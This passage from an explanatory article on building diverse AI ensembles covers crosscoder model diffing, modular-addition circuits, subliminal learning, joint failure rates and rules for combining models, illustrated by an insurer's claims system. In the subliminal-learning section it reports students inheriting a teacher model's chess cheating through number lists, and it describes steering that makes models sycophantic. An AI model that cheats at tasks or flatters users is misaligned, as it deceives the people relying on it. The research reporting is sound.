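Weakening the Qwen feature had the opposite effect, and Qwen gave a more truthful answer to a question it normally refuses. Steering Llama in the equivalent direction did almost nothing, so the two models differ in how they use the idea as well as how they represent it.

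These differences almost certainly come from training, though Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features come from. All four models are transformers, despite the word "cross-architecture" in the paper's title, and nothing about their layers would lead one of them to praise a particular government or call itself ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model started from a Qwen3 model, as its name indicates, so both may have the party feature only because of that shared origin.

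Even when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model may have learned the same concept. Llama, for example, may represent the party's positions in another way. Most of the features that the method marked as exclusive had no meaningful effect on behaviour. Some appeared only with certain random seeds, though the party feature in Qwen appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four.

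Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, came closer to isolating architecture. They trained a small mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary ("dense") transformer on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Using a crosscoder, they found 910 features exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared by both. But they did not check what the features mean or compare two dense models with different seeds, which might also have produced thousands of exclusive features. Many of the "shared" features also pointed in unrelated directions in the two models. This does not prove that the concepts differ, because separately trained models have no common axes, but it makes the count of shared features hard to trust.

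### Adding on a clock face

Language models are too complicated for anyone to write down their whole algorithm, so researchers also study small networks trained on one simple task. The most popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that networks might use. Both place each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the number of hours on the circle, and neighbouring numbers are k hours apart. On an ordinary clock, p is 12, k is 1 and w is 30°.

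The clock method adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network gives each possible answer c a score of

cos w(a + b − c),

which is highest for the correct answer.

The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies at an angle of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the midpoint is near the opposite edge at 195°, and doubling gives 390°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer gets two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza. The score is

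|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor makes the method less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, so the method cannot distinguish these sums. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

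### The claim that architecture decides

The clock method has to multiply one input by the other, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, which ordinary layers can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore expected networks with weaker attention to use the pizza method. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and varied the attention from constant, where every token always gets the same weight, to fully learned.

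The networks with weak attention mostly used the pizza method, and those with strong attention mostly used the clock method. The shift between methods was fairly sudden as attention strength increased, and it happened at a higher strength in wider networks. In two example networks, the researchers measured how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between a and b. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention, which fits the pizza formula, and 0.85 for the one with learned attention, which fits the clock formula.

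Many networks did not fit this apparent link between architecture and algorithm, and some seemed to mix the two methods. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. The others solved the task in ways the study did not fully explain.

### One algorithm or two

Later work weakened the distinction between the clock and pizza methods. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a network with constant attention, which should use the pizza method. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the network's final scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The network had added a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which helps most when the two numbers being added are nearly opposite on the circle. A network can therefore start with the pizza method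 and still produce scores like those of the clock method.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a network is adding on a 12-hour clock. One part of it computes that the answer leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Another part computes that it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so it must be 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is on both lists. Because 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors like this, so a network instead uses approximate groups of numbers that are close together on one of its circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p. This description fitted transformers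 with both kinds of attention and plain networks without attention, at depths of one to four layers.

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), argues that the clock method does not arise in practice. In hundreds of trained networks with either kind of attention, the activity of the first hidden layer formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza method. The clock method would produce only the edge of the disc. The clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also formed a filled disc.

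The same study found that a different design choice did matter. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their representations together, formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the representations loses information by flattening the torus into the disc. On one circle, 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 then have the same representation, while a network that keeps the inputs separate can still distinguish them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the disc and the torus in one family, but only the disc has a weak spot at opposite numbers.

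Even experts can struggle to tell which method a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) notes that the building blocks of either formula can explain 81% of the variation in scores made with the other, so a good fit to one does not rule out the other. In the paper's own networks, the scores hardly depended on the distance between the two numbers, as the clock formula predicts. Those networks could still have a disc in the first layer, because later layers can correct for the distance.

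### How the answer depends on the level of description

Whether constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm depends on which part of the calculation the question is about.

| Level of description | Constant and learned attention compared |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same, since both can solve every sum |
| Overall strategy | Same, since several circles each narrow down the answer |
| Activity in the first hidden layer | Same shape, a disc |
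| Final scores | Often different in how much they depend on the distance between the numbers |
| Individual weights | Different in every training run |

McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections. Two programs can store the list of places to visit in different ways, and so differ line by line, but both still implement breadth-first search.

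For choosing backups, the useful level of comparison is the one at which differences between models change which inputs they get wrong. Zhong and colleagues removed all but the three main circles from their two example networks. The network with learned attention still solved every sum, while the one with constant attention fell to 91.4%. With a single circle left, the constant-attention network failed completely when the numbers were certain distances apart. Both networks had been perfect before the removals, so no ordinary test would have revealed this difference, which could matter if a developer compressed both to save memory.

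### Independence against ease of inspection

If two models share concepts, researchers can reuse tools developed for one on the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction in Llama's activity that makes it sycophantic (it flatters and agrees with the user). They approximated this direction using features that Llama and Qwen share, then rebuilt it in Qwen from that model's directions for the same features. The rebuilt direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, although nobody had searched for such a direction in Qwen.

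Tools that examine attention do not work on Mamba. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead used Mamba's equations to calculate how strongly each token influences later ones. This helped them find parts of Mamba's activity that limited its performance. Amplifying the equivalent parts in seven state-space models raised scores by 8.27% on average. Mamba's one-token delay could also mislead a tool that looks for information about a word in the state at that word.

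Suppose a safety team has labelled 10,000 features in a transformer, and 9,000 of them have close matches in a second model. The team can reuse most of its labels, but both models may misjudge the same musical greeting card because neither has a concept that fits it. If only 2,000 features match, the second model is more likely to detect something the first one misses, but the team must then interpret thousands of unfamiliar features, some of which could be dangerous.

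A builder may avoid part of this trade-off, because models with the same concepts can still fail on different inputs. Pythia and Mamba share most of the features that researchers have been able to compare, yet Mamba is much worse at finding a number in a phone book. Models in a pair like this fail somewhat independently on tasks that depend on memory, while many of the labels from one remain useful for the other.

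## Assembling a set of different models and testing it

A second model protects only against certain failures, so a builder should begin by writing down the failure to avoid. An insurer that uses AI to check claims might write: "The system approves a claim that the policy excludes, and nobody looks at it." The insurer then knows to test the models on real policies and count wrong approvals. Several models can help here, because the harm occurs only if all of them miss the exclusion. If one model's mistake is enough to cause harm, as when a model leaks customer records, adding different models increases the risk.

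### Measure the models already at hand

The insurer should next run the models it already has on several hundred past claims and count how often all of them fail. A rule that always returns one member's answer cannot do better than Chen's ceiling of 1 − β, where β is this joint failure rate. The most it can add to the best model is therefore

available gain = (error rate of the best model) − β.

If the best model is wrong on 4% of claims and all the models fail together on 3.5%, even a perfect rule for combining them would raise accuracy by only half a percentage point. The insurer then needs a better model, or one that differs more from the others, rather than a better way to combine the ones it has.

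Chen tested 15 models on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro. The best model was right on 85% of them, and all 15 were wrong on 3%, so choosing among the models' answers could reach at most 97%, 12 points above the best model. The 3% comes from six questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%. Some of the 12 points also come from weak models' lucky guesses, which no rule could recognise.

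A high ceiling can be hard to reach. Chen tried four routers, programs that choose one model for each question, on an easier mix of tests. The best single model scored 92.3%, and the ceiling was 96.7%. The most successful router closed 9% of that gap, which could easily be chance. Another, based on GPT-5-mini, sent every question to the model with the best overall score, and the other two did worse than that model. The wording of a question apparently gives few clues about which model will get it right.

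Chen also ran 67 models on 330 competition maths problems from the MATH-500 set, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the shared failures of every pair predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. In a related calculation, predictions of joint failure based on pairs became less accurate as the number of models grew.

The 5.2% is probably too high, though. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) collected 12 answers from a single model, Qwen3-235B, to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. At least one answer was right on all but seven problems (98.6% solved). Qwen3-235B must therefore have solved at least 10 of the 17 problems that all 67 models supposedly failed. Chen's grading program may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, or the models may have reached their length limit before finishing. A grading fault would also help explain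 why the predictions based on pairs of models gave too few joint failures, since it can affect every model at once. The insurer should check its own models' joint failures by hand before paying for another model.

### Choose what to vary

After removing the faulty cases, the insurer can look for a pattern in the rest. The table lists suggested changes for some common patterns, inferred from how the different designs work.

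| Pattern in the joint failures | What to try |
|---|---|
| False facts that many websites repeat | A model with different training data, or a trusted source for one model to consult |
| Wrong details from long documents | A model with more full attention, or a program that searches the text |
| Losing track of many amendments | A model whose recurrent layers can make swaps, or a program that applies the changes in order |
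| Misread numbers and product codes | A byte-level model |
| Hasty first answers | Reasoning before the answer, or a diffusion model |
| Flattery and other habits from post-training | A model with different post-training and starting weights |

Several of these remedies need no new architecture, so it makes sense to try them first. Even varying the prompt can help. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that giving one model 12 different prompts worked better for checking proofs than repeating the best prompt 12 times.

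### Remove hidden links

Two models with different architectures may still have learned from the same source. Most developers draw on many of the same web pages. Many also train on synthetic text, and if two of them use the same teacher model to write it, both of their models can learn the teacher's mistakes. Suppose an insurance policy covers burst pipes but not river floods, and the teacher treats a flood as a burst pipe. A transformer and a state-space model trained on its examples may then both approve flood claims. Distillation is an even closer link, because it trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Similar post-training can also give unrelated models the same habits, for instance if their developers use the same sample conversations or the same model as a judge.

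The insurer should ask each supplier which starting weights, teachers, main data sources, post-training data and judges were used for its model. It should treat a missing answer as a possible link between the models. It should also check what the models share in its own system, such as a search tool, a set of instructions or a program that reads scanned forms. If that program misreads a date, every model will use the wrong date.

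### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a teacher model's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes this type of experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers, then train a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes shows the same obsession, giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

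Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, so it also comes to love cats. In a model with different weights, the same numbers do not correspond to that direction.

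More worrying traits can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at a computer chess game, then trained students only on number lists the teacher had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. The team also taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained other models on its answers to unrelated questions. Another copy of the same Qwen model improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, but NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 9.5%, about the same as a control model's 9.3%. In the original study by Cloud and colleagues, a preference also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

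However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without shared starting weights. They counted a run as a transfer if the student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column of the table gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal among the runs counted as transfers.

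| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

These figures are for training on the teacher's number lists. Different starting weights gave much less protection in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This channel is more direct than a list of numbers because the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even when no animal appears in the text.

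Preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, can also give unrelated models the same trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to select examples from such data so that they pass a hidden trait to different kinds of student model. A shared component may also spread a trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) took a student model that had picked up a preference for an animal from number lists and made it the new text-reading component of an image generator. The generator then drew that animal more often.

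These results suggest that starting weights matter more than the type of layer when mixing architectures. A transformer and a state-space model trained from scratch have different starting weights, which should make it harder for hidden traits to pass between them through ordinary text. Two separately trained transformers should have much the same protection. A hybrid converted from a transformer may not, because it starts with most of the original's weights. These are inferences, since none of the studies compared a transformer with a state-space model. Different weights also don't protect against mistakes stated openly in the teacher's text.

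### Select the members

The members should be similarly accurate, or the weaker ones will outvote the best. Chen tested all 455 possible trios of the 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on the easier mix of tests.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) accounts for correlated errors by building the set one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers reveal the most about the correct answer beyond what the existing members reveal. On yes-or-no versions of two question sets and on film reviews, this beat choosing the most accurate models, which the paper proves would be best if errors were independent. The method requires a good supply of questions with known answers.

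Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how little a very large set can achieve. Suppose every model has accuracy α and every pair has the same correlation ρ between the underlying scores that determine whether a model errs. With more and more models, the error rate falls only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α is 0.85 and ρ is 0.5, the limit is 7%, so even a thousand such models would still be wrong on about one question in 14.

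A builder without labelled questions can compare the models' ordinary writing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compress together. If C is the size of a compressed text, the distance between responses x and y is

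(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If they compress to 800 bytes together, the distance is (800 − 400) / 500 = 0.8. If they share many phrases and compress to 600, the distance is 0.4. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement after shuffling the bytes within each response, and removed whatever they could predict from the shuffled versions. This leaves the part of the distance that depends on how the text is arranged, not on its length or which characters it uses.

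Models whose responses were further apart by this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it fell to about half that size when the researchers measured meaning with a better model.

They then picked the 200 most varied of the 501,942 possible sets of five. Under a majority vote, these gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable sets. Correct answers rose only from 71.6 to 72.4. The comparison was with other sets of five, so it does not show whether the chosen sets beat their own best member. The measure also doesn't separate differences caused by architecture from those caused by data or post-training. It is an easy way to draw up a shortlist, but the insurer still has to count joint failures on its own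 claims.

### Choose a rule for combining them

The rule determines which mistakes reach the customer. Suppose three models calculate the payout on 1,000 claims. All three are right on 800, two on 100, one on 60 and none on 40. The table shows how four rules might perform. The voting rule refers a claim to a person if no two models agree.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
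| Best model alone | 910 | 90 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 900 | 70 | 30 |
| Perfect router | 960 | 40 | 0 |
| Answer only if all agree | 800 | 20 | 180 |

**Voting** is simple and works with any models whose answers a program can compare, but every model has to process every claim. **Routing** needs only one model per claim, so it can save money even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Chen's results give little reason to expect a router to come close to the third row, unless the type of claim clearly shows which model to trust.

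**Averaging** the models' probabilities can keep a confident model from being outvoted, as in the taxi example, and can be more accurate than every member. Suppose that on two yes-or-no questions model A gives the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and model B gives it 0.4 and 0.9. Each model prefers the right answer only once, but the right answer averages 0.65 on both questions, so a system that chooses the option with the higher average is right both times. The system must choose that option every time, because *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that drawing the answer at random from the averaged probabilities can't be more accurate, on average, than using the better model alone. Averaging can also select an option that was every model's second choice, so Chen's ceiling does not apply to it. But it requires the models' probabilities, which many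 commercial services do not reveal.

**Stopping on disagreement** fits the insurer's problem best, because a person can review the claims on which the models disagree, and only a unanimous wrong answer gets through. In Liu's model, the probability of a unanimous wrong answer is β × sᴹ, where β is the share of claims on which all the models fail together, s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer, and M is the number of models. If three models fail together on 4% of claims and s is 0.6, they agree on a wrong answer on about 0.9% of claims.

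In Liu's tests, all the models in a panel gave the same wrong answer on at most 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500 and two rounds of the AIME competition. On MMLU-Pro they did so on 14.3% of questions. A grading fault may also have inflated this figure, because the panel scored only 46% on MMLU-Pro, while six of Chen's models scored between 74% and 86.5%.

Unanimous answers still need spot checks. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13–22% of the time on three tests and 79% of the time on a much harder one. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous votes tested. Giving it retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14–27% of the wrong votes and 3–6% of the correct ones. A system could use this difference to decide which unanimous answers to send to a person.

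Free-text answers are harder to compare, because two models can word the same answer differently. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, instead run the first model's answer through a second model and score it by how improbable its words are under that model. On MMLU, a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one 73% of the time, compared with 59% when the score was the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not have to be more capable. On general-knowledge questions, the first model's own uncertainty was often as good a guide. Gorbett and Jana credit "architectural diversity" for the MMLU result, but the same-sized models they compared were transformers from different developers.

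### When to ask one strong model again

Asking one model the same question several times and taking the majority answer corrects occasional errors, but it reinforces errors the model makes most of the time. If a model gets a question wrong on 30% of independent attempts, the majority of five attempts is wrong 16% of the time. If it gets the question wrong on 70% of attempts, the majority is wrong 84% of the time.

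Chen compared the two approaches using six models of similar accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a vote of three different models beat three attempts by the best model by 2.7 points on average, though the advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points depending on how the data were split. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2 points and could have been chance. Liu found a larger advantage on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Qwen3-235B generated 12 answers to each problem, and its most frequent answer was right on 11 problems. A panel that included three other models chose from the same answers and was right on 17.

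Repeated sampling is therefore the better choice if the other available models are clearly weaker, or if the strong model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. A builder can also combine the two by sampling several models repeatedly. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) took 181 questions that every model had failed and gave three of the models five more attempts at each, with more randomness. At least one of the 15 answers was right on 46% of the questions. The joint failure rate for one answer per model can therefore overstate how many questions the models are unable to answer, although the system still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

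### Test the whole system, then test it again

The final test needs cases that were not used to choose the models or the rule. With half a million possible sets of five, some will look good by luck on the questions used to select them. The insurer should run the complete system, including the people who handle referrals, and compare it with the best model alone and with the best model asked as many times as the whole set. It should also plant difficult cases, such as flood claims that describe the damage as a burst pipe. To show that wrong approvals occur on less than one claim in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 representative claims with no wrong approvals.

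Some checks for shared errors don't require the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models two opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose that two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check reveals a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other four pairs, where the models were wrong but consistent. In tests of the models' text answers, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. The insurer could run this check on live insurance claims between full tests.

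The models should be tested together again after every update, because a supplier may have changed a model's architecture, data or teacher. Higher accuracy does not guarantee fewer joint failures. For example, two models might each be wrong on 10% of claims and fail together on 2%. After an update, each is wrong on only 6%, but they fail together on 4%, so twice as many wrong approvals get through. Updating one model at a time makes it easier to find the cause of such a change. The test should include some old cases for comparison and some new ones that the updated model cannot have seen in training.

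### Signs that a set is diverse in name only

- Two members started from the same weights, even if they have different brand names.
- One member is a conversion or distillation of another, or both learned from the same teacher.
- The supplier does not disclose a model's architecture or origin, but the builder counts it as different.
- The members fail together about as often as two training runs of one design.
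- They make the same odd mistakes, such as inventing the same source or the same wrong figure.
- They depend on the same search results, instructions or document reader.
- The evidence of diversity is a list of developers, a low average correlation between pairs, or a multiple-choice test that doesn't resemble the real task.
- The builder chose the set and tested it on the same questions.
- The router nearly always picks the same model, or the vote almost never changes that model's answer.
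- The last test of joint failures took place before the latest update.
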